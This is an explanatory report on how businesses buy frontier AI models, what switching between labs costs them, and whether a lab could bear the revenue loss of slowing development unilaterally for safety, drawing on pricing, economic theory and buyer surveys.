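# Customer switching between frontier AI models and the revenue cost of falling behind

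## How frontier models are sold, and the argument that a lab cannot afford to slow down

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the leading ones, and the industry calls such companies labs. Businesses use frontier models to write software, answer customers' questions, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They pay for much of this by usage, and they can buy from two or three labs at once.

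That freedom matters to a dispute about AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and employees at several labs want AI development to slow down so that safety work can keep up. A common reply is that no lab can slow down alone, because its customers would switch to a rival and it would lose the revenue that pays for its computers and staff. Whether the reply is right depends on how fast customers switch and how long a lab could operate on the money it already has.

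### How a business buys a model

The basic way to buy access to a frontier model is through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's model. The developer bills by the token, a small piece of text that averages about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. Customers pay one rate for input tokens, the text they send, and a higher rate for output tokens, the text the model writes. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The previous version cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

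Single jobs are cheap. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, the model Claude Opus 5 spends an hour on a coding task, reading 50,000 tokens at $5 per million and writing 15,000 at $25 per million. Input costs 25 cents, output 37.5 cents and running time 8 cents, for a total of about 70 cents. If the system has stored 40,000 of the input tokens from an earlier request, the total falls to about 52 cents. Customers who can wait for answers pay half price for tokens. Customers are billed for each month's actual use, which matters most for switching, because a customer on these terms who sends no requests next month owes nothing.

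With a subscription, by contrast, a firm pays a fixed monthly fee for each employee who uses the model developer's own applications. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 OpenAI charged $30 per user per month for its Business plan and negotiated the price of its Enterprise plan. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens through the API. A firm that wants to leave a subscription has to wait for the term to run out and get its staff used to another tool.

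The largest customers negotiate committed-spend contracts, in which they promise to spend at least a certain sum over a period, often a year or more, in return for a lower price. These contracts slow the loss of revenue, because a customer who no longer wants the product still owes the minimum. However, the economist Ike Brannon argued in *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (RealClearMarkets) that large customers can delay, renegotiate or abandon their contracts, though his article is an opinion piece, not a study of contract terms.

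Businesses can also buy models through the cloud provider that already rents them computing. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider sends the invoice for Claude. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic meters the use and bills through Microsoft's marketplace. Buying through a cloud provider makes a model easy to adopt and easy to drop, because the firm already has the account and the contract. Google sells its own Gemini models alongside Claude, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's, so a firm can switch developers without changing its cloud provider.

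### One application, two developers

Buying models from more than one developer at the same time is called multi-sourcing (economists say multihoming). Suppose a retailer has accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs a program that uses a model to draft replies to customers' emails. The code around the model, called a harness, gives the model its instructions and controls the tools it can use, such as a search of past orders. Software called a router sits between the harness and the developers and sends each request to a chosen model.

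The program handles 100,000 emails a month, and each takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. That makes 200 million tokens in and 50 million out. On GPT-5.5, at the June price, the month costs $1,000 for input and $1,500 for output. Then Anthropic brings out Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 per million, and the same month's work would cost $1,800 instead of $2,500. The retailer changes a line in the router's settings, and OpenAI's $2,500 a month is gone. (OpenAI has newer models by now, and different models cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a real buyer would have to test before trusting this sum.)

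Changing the line is easy, but the retailer also has to check that the new model follows the old instructions, searches the orders correctly and doesn't promise refunds it shouldn't. The switching cost is all of this work and risk, not including the new model's price. Surveys of buyers can indicate how large it is in practice.

The retailer also need not move everything. It might send the angry emails to the more expensive model and the rest to the cheaper one, or keep the second developer as a backup in case the first becomes unavailable. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had gone offline for several weeks in mid-2026 because of export controls. With multi-sourcing, a lab can lose a lot of revenue without losing any customers, so customer counts are a poor guide to how it is doing.

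### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that a lab can't afford to slow down alone is really a chain of claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Customers can leave cheaply. Economic theory explains what makes switching costs high or low, and surveys of business buyers show how much work a change of model takes.
2. Customers do leave when a rival's model is better, or as good and cheaper. Usage logs, which record how much work each model handles, can show this around the date of a release.
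3. The loss comes quickly, in months rather than years. Payment records follow the money from month to month, and there are a few developers whose decline one can trace.
4. Revenue is what pays for computing and staff. Company accounts show how far this is true, and what other money a lab has.
5. So a lab that slows down alone soon loses the means to do frontier work. Nobody has observed this directly in a leading lab that chose to stop, so it has to be estimated from the rest.

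Some buyers talk as if the argument's early premises were obvious. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Matt Rogers, chief executive of the food-recycling company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on a supplier in this market because someone else may leap ahead. These are two executives' impressions. Rogers was also talking about price, and a cheaper rival threatens a lab whether or not it has slowed down.

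The conclusion does not fully follow from the premises. Market growth can offset a loss of share. If the market triples in a year while a lab's share of spend (its part of the money customers pay for models) halves, the lab's revenue still grows by 50%. Labs have also raised enormous sums from investors, and a lab could survive a fall in revenue if its investors kept funding it through a slow year. They might not, since the same fall could frighten them off.

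### What "slowing down" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and the cost in revenue is different for each.

A lab can slow down by training its stronger model on schedule and then holding it back for some weeks or months of testing. It loses sales only while a rival has a better model on the market, and if the losses grow too large, it can start selling the finished model.

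If a lab stops training stronger models, it has none in reserve and falls further behind each time a rival releases a new one. It can still cut prices, improve its harness and find cheaper ways to run the model it has. It saves some of the cost of training, but it still has to meet any compute commitments it has signed (contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years).

A lab can also train stronger models and keep them for internal use. To customers, this looks the same as stopping, because the product on sale doesn't improve. The lab still pays for training, but its researchers can use the stronger model and it can sell the model later. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the worry inside both companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*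 (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the same reporting, says staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models. The narrower products would presumably preserve part of the revenue.

Anthropic's own steps so far are milder than a permanent stop. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Customers will notice this, if at all, as a later release. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. That wait restricts only internal use, so it should directly cost almost no revenue.

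### Who has made the argument

Amodei has described the pressure more openly than most. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." He then said that Anthropic was trying to keep its "10x revenue curve going" (Fortune, February 17, 2026). So the pressure he described was partly to keep growing tenfold a year, which goes well beyond survival.

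In an interview reported by Fortune (2026) on February 14, Amodei said that a data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, so a lab has to commit to it before knowing what it will earn. If a lab bought computing on the expectation of $1 trillion in revenue and got $800 billion, he said, no hedge on Earth could save it from bankruptcy. This would mean that a lab can fail while its revenue is still rising, if revenue rises less than the lab had counted on. But Amodei was giving a reason to buy less computing, and a lab's exposure to a slowdown depends partly on how much it chose to commit to buying.

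He has also said, more bluntly, that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will have a hard time, a remark TechRadar reported in *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*.

Anthropic's formal policy has moved the same way. On February 24, 2026, the company removed a commitment to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules for stronger models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on the change, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining to TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

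In October, Anthropic filed its prospectus to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but in his reading any further measures have to be industry-wide. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds the next AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Companies spell out every danger to the business in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this claim should be discounted somewhat.

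Several of the reasons labs give for not slowing alone have nothing to do with revenue, though they are easily confused with those that do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* grants that one lab could pause immediately, but argues that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change who the front-runner is. That objection would apply even to a lab with unlimited money. So would the fear of handing the lead to China, which appears in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Lab employees took a similar view in July 2026, when they asked in an open letter for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, Fortune reported.

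*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says one benefit of a coordinated slowdown is that labs would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a lab slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would go out of business.

### The case that a rich lab could bear a delay

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It could therefore pay its staff through several bad quarters. Its compute commitments would be harder to meet. He counts roughly $800 billion of them in the same filing, about six times the company's cash, although the payments are due over years.

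Anthropic has also shown some willingness to sacrifice commercial advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He disclosed the six-week training delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and called it "very substantial" in a race where, as Lotz quotes him, the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He evidently thought Anthropic could withstand a six-week delay, but on his own description of the race, a six-month delay could put the company clearly behind.

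Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by Anthropic's record. He says the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also questions how far ahead a safety-minded lab needs to be, since it can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, conceding in a footnote that the example still works from behind, though less powerfully. If so, the lab needs enough revenue to stay close to the frontier, which is easier than leading it.

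Some supporters of a unilateral pause even expect it to win customers' trust. They point to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, which they say helped the company's business more than it hurt it. The comparison seems weak because refusing the Pentagon's terms did not make Claude any worse for other customers, whereas if a lab stops improving its models, the product falls behind for all of its customers.

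## What economic theory predicts about switching and lost revenue

How far a model can fall behind before customers leave depends on what leaving costs them. A customer comes out ahead by changing models if

yearly gain × years the new model stays the best choice × chance the swap works > switching cost.

A customer's expected gain from switching depends on the yearly gain, how long the new model's advantage lasts, and the chance that the new model works well for the customer. The yearly gain is the saving on the bill plus the value of better work. The advantage often lasts well under a year, because another rival may release something better or the old supplier may catch up. A new model can also do well on public tests but badly on the customer's own work, and the customer pays the switching cost even if that happens. Surveys of buyers give some idea of how often it does.

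A customer that spends $2 million a year on models and could save 20% by switching would gain $400,000 a year. If the switch costs $70,000 and is sure to work, it pays for itself in about nine weeks. If it has a four-in-five chance of working, the new model has to stay the best choice for about eleven weeks for the expected savings to cover the cost, or about eighteen weeks if the chance is one in two.

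A customer that spends $50,000 a year would save $10,000, so the same swap would take seven years to pay off. Its software is probably simpler, which would make the swap cheaper, but the work of testing a model doesn't shrink in proportion to the bill. The swap would have to cost less than $4,000 to pay off within six months at four-in-five odds. A lab undercut by a rival should therefore expect its biggest customers to switch first, except where committed-spend contracts hold them.

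A better model can be worth more to a customer than its entire bill, which is the most a lower price could save. If a better model saves the small customer's staff 15 hours a week at $60 an hour, it is worth $46,800 a year, and the time to recover the cost of switching drops from seven years to about a year and a half. A lab that slows down falls behind on quality as well as price, so its customers have more reason to switch than the price difference alone would give them.

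### What goes into the switching cost

Much of the cost of switching models comes from rewriting and retesting what a customer has built around the old one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) lists instructions, guardrails and multi-step workflows as examples. It also cites tests in which rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changed which model performed better. So a customer that has spent a year tuning its instructions to one model may get worse results when it uses them with a better model.

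Staying with the same developer also has costs, because custom training done on one version of a model can work less well after an update. For a customer that would have upgraded anyway, the switching cost is only the work beyond what the upgrade would have required.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the cost of switching models can grow even while token prices fall, because developers use different formats for calling tools and because a model's stored memory of past work is hard to export. Shared standards for connecting models to tools reduce this cost. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), routers also reduce it, though a product built around one model's special features or custom training stays hard to move.

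A customer who switches providers halfway through a long task loses the discount on stored text, and this part of the switching cost has been measured. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) sent the same history to a current provider that had stored it and to a new one that hadn't. The new provider charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as much for one of 200,000. When neither had stored the text, the new provider was 44% to 47% cheaper. Losing the discount can keep a customer from switching during a task, but it doesn't stop them from sending the next task to another provider.

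### Why a customer might wait

Frequent releases shorten the time a new model stays the best choice, and that can make it sensible to sit still. Suppose the $2 million customer can save 20% today but expects an offer in two months that would save 30%. Each swap costs $70,000 and is sure to work. Over the next year:

- switching now and staying put gains $330,000;
- switching now and again in two months gains about $427,000;
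- waiting and switching once gains $430,000.

Waiting is slightly better, because two months of the smaller saving are worth $67,000 and a swap costs $70,000. Switching twice would save more if the better offer were three months away, or if the first swap left the customer with software that works with either model, halving the cost of the second.

Customers who delay switching won't stay long with a lab that has stopped improving, because its rivals' lead grows with each release. If a better offer arrives every two months, this customer switches as soon as the saving available today exceeds 21%.

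Whether a customer switches also depends on what it expects from its current supplier. If the lab says its next model is six weeks late, the customer may well wait for it instead of switching. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of switching, note that a company can announce a product early so that more buyers wait for it. A lab that announces it has stopped developing new models gives its customers nothing to wait for. When rivals released better models in the past, customers could expect their own supplier to catch up, so the switching that followed may understate how readily customers would leave a lab that has stopped.

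### Old customers and new ones

The classic theory of switching costs starts with one customer, two identical suppliers and two years. Serving the customer costs either supplier $100 a year, and switching costs the customer $20. In the second year, the supplier that already has the customer can charge just under $120, because the rival can't go below $100 and the customer would still have to pay $20 to move. Both suppliers expect this, so they compete for the customer in the first year and push the price down to $80. In general, the price is the supplier's cost minus the switching cost in the first year and the supplier's cost plus the switching cost in the second, so the total is the same as it would be without switching costs. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

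So the switching cost measures how much protection the old supplier has. A $70,000 switching cost is only 3.5% of a year's bill for the $2 million customer, but more than the whole bill for the $50,000 customer. The pattern is similar in older markets such as Norwegian bank lending, where Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that switching costs came to about 4% of the loan, and more for small customers.

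They also point out that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers with low quality as easily as with high prices. A lab that stops improving its models uses up the protection that switching costs give it, even if unintentionally. Each customer stays until the extra value of a rival's better model exceeds the cost of switching. Since that cost differs between customers, theory suggests that the lab will lose them gradually, starting with those who have the lowest switching costs.

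New customers have no such tie, so every lab can compete for them. A lab that charges everyone the same list price must choose between a high price, which earns more from customers who can't easily leave, and a low price, which wins new customers who will bring in profit later. Economists write a supplier's value today as this year's profit plus the discounted value of the customers it carries into next year. The more customers a supplier already has, the more it gains from a high price, so big suppliers tend to lose share to small ones. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat cat" effect.

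A supplier that needs cash is more inclined to charge a high price. In one study of supermarkets, the chains under the most financial strain raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. A lab that had stopped improving but still had computing bills to pay would have the same incentive. Its revenue might hold up well for a few quarters while it was losing the customers it would need later.

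Market growth limits how much revenue lock-in can protect. If spending on models grows fivefold in a year, four-fifths of next year's spending will be new. Some of it will come from existing customers, who have an account with the incumbent and staff used to its product. But a new project has no old instructions to rewrite for another model, so the incumbent's advantage there is small.

### Spending that moves while the customer stays

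Most of the classic models assume that each buyer uses one supplier at a time. Multi-sourcing changes what a switching cost protects.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish two types of switching cost. A transactional cost recurs with every switch, such as returning rented equipment and renting from another supplier. A learning cost arises only once, so a buyer who has learned to use both products can switch between them freely. Much of the work of changing models, such as setting up the account, passing the security review and adapting the harness, looks like a learning cost. Testing is an exception, because each new model needs fresh tests. Still, a customer that has done the one-time work for two labs has already done most of what it takes to move work between them.

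A customer that uses more than one lab can choose between them job by job. Suppose a customer spends $2 million on ten jobs of equal size, with eight at one lab and two at another. If the second lab releases a better model and five jobs move to it, the first lab keeps the customer, but its revenue from that customer drops from $1.6 million to $600,000. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) finds that businesses rarely replace one lab with another and mostly add labs.

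Net revenue retention reflects more of this loss than a count of customers does. It divides what a group of customers pays now by what the same group paid a year earlier, and here it is 37.5%. But retention can exceed 100% even when a lab has lost a large share of its customers' spending. If the customer's total spending had also tripled, the first lab's three jobs would bring in $1.8 million, and retention would be 112.5%.

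Multi-sourcing also helps a lab that is behind keep some customers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) distinguishes vertical differences between models, where all buyers agree which model is better, from horizontal differences, where buyers prefer different models at the same price. If models differed only vertically, the best one at each price would take all the demand. With horizontal differences, a developer without the most capable model can keep customers and charge above cost, because its model still suits some jobs best. It is uncertain how long that lasts for a model that never improves, since a rival may eventually do those jobs better too.

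### Losing share, losing growth and losing revenue

A lab's revenue is the size of the market multiplied by the lab's share of spend. Suppose the market is $50 billion a year and a lab has 40% of it, or $20 billion. Over the next year, the lab's share halves while the market grows to five times its size. The lab then has 20% of $250 billion, or $50 billion, which is 2.5 times its earlier revenue.

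This lab has lost share. It has also lost growth, because at its old share it would have earned $100 billion. It has not lost revenue. For that, its share would have had to fall below 8%. In a slower market, the same loss of share does far more damage:

| Market growth over the year | Revenue after share falls from 40% to 20% | Share below which revenue falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $20 billion → $50 billion | 8% |
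| 2 times | $20 billion → $20 billion | 20% |
| 1.2 times | $20 billion → $12 billion | 33% |

The three losses affect a lab differently. Lost revenue makes it harder to pay staff. Lost growth endangers a lab that ordered computing because it expected $100 billion in revenue, which is the danger Amodei described. Lost share weakens the lab against its rivals. In the fivefold case, the rivals' combined revenue grows from $30 billion to $200 billion, and they can spend much of the increase on better models.

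The size of the market and a lab's share of it are linked, though, because the market grows partly through better models doing work that older ones can't. Suppose that $200 billion of the $250 billion pays for tasks that only the newer models can handle. A lab with last year's model competes for the other $50 billion. If it keeps 40% of that, it earns $20 billion, the same as before the market grew, and its share of the whole market is 8%.

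### The falling price of a model that stands still

Spending on the older tasks may shrink as well, because rivals find cheaper ways to do them. The research group Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

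The cost of matching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a lab that stops improving its models loses this premium first, and quickly.

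*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates a smaller fall, of five to ten times a year. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, add to the pressure. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

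At the 13-fold rate, if the lab changes neither its model nor its price for a year, a rival can do the $2 million customer's work for about $154,000. The $70,000 swap would pay for itself in two weeks. To keep the customer for another year, the lab would have to cut the customer's annual bill by 89%, to about $224,000. The $50,000 customer would save only $46,000 a year by leaving, less than the swap would cost. With a single list price, the lab has to choose between cutting it for everyone and losing the large customer. Big price gaps do move whole accounts. The startup Lindy reportedly shifted all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

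List prices have fallen much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found that, from January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year, while the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year in the main estimate, and by 29% to 59% under other assumptions, but showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

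These results are compatible with Epoch AI's because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, which isn't the model most customers use, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's index also measures the price per token, while Epoch AI measures the price per answer, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens. Neither measures exactly what a customer pays for finished work. Zhu's prices leave out private discounts, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for costs in the market.

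List prices hold up mainly because developers keep replacing their models. A lab can charge $5 per million tokens year after year if it sells a better model each year, even as the price of last year's capability falls. A lab that stops releasing better models can't rely on the 7% figure. It can keep its price and lose volume, or it can cut its price. Keeping up with the typical price for its level of capability would require cuts of about 40% a year on Zhu's main estimate, while matching the cheapest rival would require cuts of about 92% a year on Epoch AI's. If customers bought the same amount as before, $20 billion of yearly revenue would fall after one year to $12 billion in the first case and about $1.5 billion in the second.

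## What surveys of business buyers show

In surveys, firms report which developers they buy from, and those that have replaced a model report how much work it took and whether the new model did the job. Most of the surveys' sponsors have something to gain from the results. The venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. In reports from December 2025 and January 2026, each firm named the developer it partly owns as the leader in business spending on models.

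### Two investors, two leaders

Menlo Ventures' figures go back to 2023, but they haven't always measured the same thing. In July 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and at companies with 5,000 or more employees. It asked what share of their AI work ran on each model, and gave larger applications more weight. According to a footnote, the results describe usage, "not spend".

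That December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) put much the same question to 495 US decision-makers for *2025*, Menlo's yearly report, but presented the result as an estimate of dollars spent, after comparing it with the financial figures they could find. Menlo had described OpenAI's 50% for 2023 as a share of usage in July, but in December it called the same figure a share of spending. The series up to 2025 therefore mostly records usage, roughly converted into dollars.

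Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives shares of business spending on APIs. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for the report between September 8 and 26, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). The 2024 figures below come from a passage of Menlo's 2024 report that Willison (2024) quoted.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | What Menlo said it measured |
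|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | Usage, later relabelled spend |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | no figure | "Market share", later relabelled spend |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | Usage |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | Spend, estimated from usage |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | API spend |

A cheap model can have a much larger share of usage than of spending. In Menlo's 2026 figures, open-weight models account for 19% of the tokens that US businesses use and 4% of the spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens comes to about 4% of the bill.

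The same effect may explain part of Google's fall from 21% to 9%. A developer that handles many cheap requests has a larger share of usage than of spending, and one customer told Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that "Gemini is cheap." If Menlo's 2026 estimate tracks spending more closely than its 2025 estimate did, part of the fall comes from the change in measurement.

A few very large buyers also strongly affect the 2026 totals. Menlo's respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending, an average of about $10 million each, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). The average firm spent 2.5 times what it planned, but the median firm spent only 1.2 times its plan. So Anthropic's 55% could depend on the choices of a small group, and it doesn't mean that 55% of firms prefer Claude.

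Andreessen Horowitz got quite different numbers from its survey of 100 executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies, all with at least $500 million in yearly revenue (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. Its models were used in live applications by 78% of the companies, and Anthropic's by 44%. The firm discloses its stake in OpenAI. It also says that its respondents came from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and that their companies may be ahead of others in adopting AI.

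The disagreement between the surveys may reflect their different samples as well as their sponsors' investments. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding startups, while Menlo included startups and gave extra weight to large applications. Anthropic was strongest in coding, with 54% of the market to OpenAI's 21% in Menlo's December estimate. Leaving out coding startups would therefore make Anthropic look smaller, regardless of Andreessen Horowitz's investment in OpenAI.

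Both surveys show Anthropic gaining share among large firms as well as among startups. Neither survey can establish which lab was ahead, and payment records can't either, because they miss the purchases that large firms often make on negotiated contracts or through cloud providers.

### Buying from several labs

Surveys that cover the question all find that companies commonly use models from more than one developer. In Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. That figure includes models that companies are only testing, so the share paying three or more developers for models in live use is presumably lower.

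The firm's previous survey, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that 37% of respondents used five or more models, up from 29% the year before. Companies bought from several suppliers mainly because different models suited different jobs, though they also wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Some users preferred Claude for completing code and Gemini for designing a system, an example of the horizontal differences that Fradkin describes.

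Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 technology buyers on which models they used and planned to keep using. By March 2026, 56% named OpenAI, 48% Claude, 40% Gemini and 7% Grok, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by SaaStr. These add up to 151%, so the average firm uses models from at least 1.5 developers. A year earlier, 21% had named Claude. OpenAI peaked at 62% in September 2025 and fell six points by March, so many of Claude's new customers must have kept OpenAI or not been its customers before.

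A Harris Poll survey published by Dataiku points the same way but is weaker evidence. Of the 600 chief information officers surveyed, 81% expected to rely on two or more model providers in 2026. The survey measures expectations, and Dataiku, which sells software for building AI applications, uses the result to argue for software that makes models easy to change.

Okta's log-in records from more than 20,000 organisations show that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. These records are more reliable than recollection, but Okta counts Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so a firm with Microsoft's office software and ChatGPT counts as using more than one. The records also leave out models that firms reach through cloud providers or routers. Okta sells log-in software that works across suppliers, so it benefits when firms use many of them.

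None of these counts shows how a firm divides its money between its suppliers.

### Most changes of model stay with the same lab

Menlo's July 2025 report has the most direct evidence on how often firms leave a vendor. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had upgraded to another model from the same vendor, and 23% hadn't changed models. The remaining 11% had "switched vendors". Menlo concluded that switching is "relatively easy, but increasingly rare".

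With 150 respondents, 11% is 16 or 17 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could easily have been 6% or 16%. Menlo also has a reason to favor this result, because loyal customers make Anthropic more valuable. Still, a loyal market would have made it harder for Anthropic to take customers from OpenAI.

A study of software code, rather than survey answers, gives a similar figure. AI companies eventually retire their old models, and every application that uses one then has to switch to another model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that programmers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Among the 2,236 changes that named the replacement, only 8% switched to a different provider. Between 68% and 74% stayed with the same provider, and 16% added a second provider alongside it.

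This is a fairly hard test of loyalty, because owners could not keep the old model and had to do some of the work of changing anyway. Many of the applications had stopped working before anyone fixed them, but their owners were no more likely to switch providers. However, public code includes many small projects whose owners have little money at stake, and a company with a $2 million bill would have more reason to compare offers.

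Both figures come from a market where existing suppliers had newer models to offer. In Menlo's survey, 77% of respondents changed models within a year, and most of them could do so without switching to another lab. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had already adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. A lab that stopped releasing models would have no upgrade to offer such customers, so its losses could be well above 11%, though nobody has asked buyers what they would do in that case.

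In Menlo's 2024 survey, firms gave four reasons for moving to a new model about equally often: security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). By mid-2025, Menlo was reporting that firms switched for performance, not price. But at about the same time, one executive told Andreessen Horowitz that all the models did most tasks well enough, so price had become much more important. Both can be right, because Andreessen Horowitz found that companies wanted leading models for their most demanding applications and often chose by cost alone for simple internal ones. A lab that stopped improving its models would therefore probably lose the demanding work first.

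### Replacing a model, step by step

Verint Systems, which sells customer service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in its question-answering product because the model was nearing retirement. The product handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for call-centre staff. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the company chose the new model. Together with other companies' accounts, the paper shows what a customer has to redo when it switches models.

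1. The customer vets the candidates before testing them. Verint checked for bias, privacy and licensing problems, and for the cost of running each model in the regions where its clients' data has to stay. Eleven models passed.

2. The new model has to fit the software around it. Verint's product expects each answer in a fixed format, and two of OpenAI's open-weight models couldn't produce it consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the engineers added examples to its instructions. An agent, a system in which the model carries out a task over many steps, also has to call each tool correctly. Some new models even reject settings that the old one accepted, so changing the model's name in the code isn't enough.

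3. The engineers check the prompts, which are the written instructions to the model, and rewrite them where necessary. One question from a user may pass through several. *AI Assurance* (2026) lists a safety check, a step that works out what the user wants, a rewrite of the query, the answer itself and its formatting, each with a prompt that needs checking again.

4. They test the answers. Verint's staff first graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far they could trust an automatic grader. They then compared the models on correct answers, on how often each said it didn't know, and on style and speed. They dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet for being too slow, with a typical response time of 1.7 seconds on one test against 1.2 for the old model.

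5. They adapt the harness to the new model. Box, which sells software for storing and managing companies' documents, tests harnesses and models in combination to see which pairs work. Its technology chief, Ben Kus, said that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". In his view the harness makes more difference to the results than the choice among the leading models.

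6. If the customer has fine-tuned the old model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, it has to do that again or go without. PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it during internal testing, which improved accuracy but not enough. It later decided to fine-tune less, partly because each new model meant starting over. The Box and PayPal accounts both come from Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*.

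Verint's prompt, written for Claude, worked "surprisingly well" on the other models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved the results. By contrast, an executive told Andreessen Horowitz that their company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of instructions for each agent, and that changing models had become a big engineering job. The difference is probably due to the application. Verint's model reads some text and answers a question about it, whereas an agent works in steps, and a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones.

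The amount of code programmers had to add in Kim's study follows the same pattern. The median was 6 lines for an application that only sends prompts, 63 for one with agents or tools, 155 for one that searches documents before answering, and 693 for a fine-tuned one. Of the applications in the study, 78% only sent prompts. Lines of code don't measure most of the work of testing, and many of these projects seem to have been tested very little.

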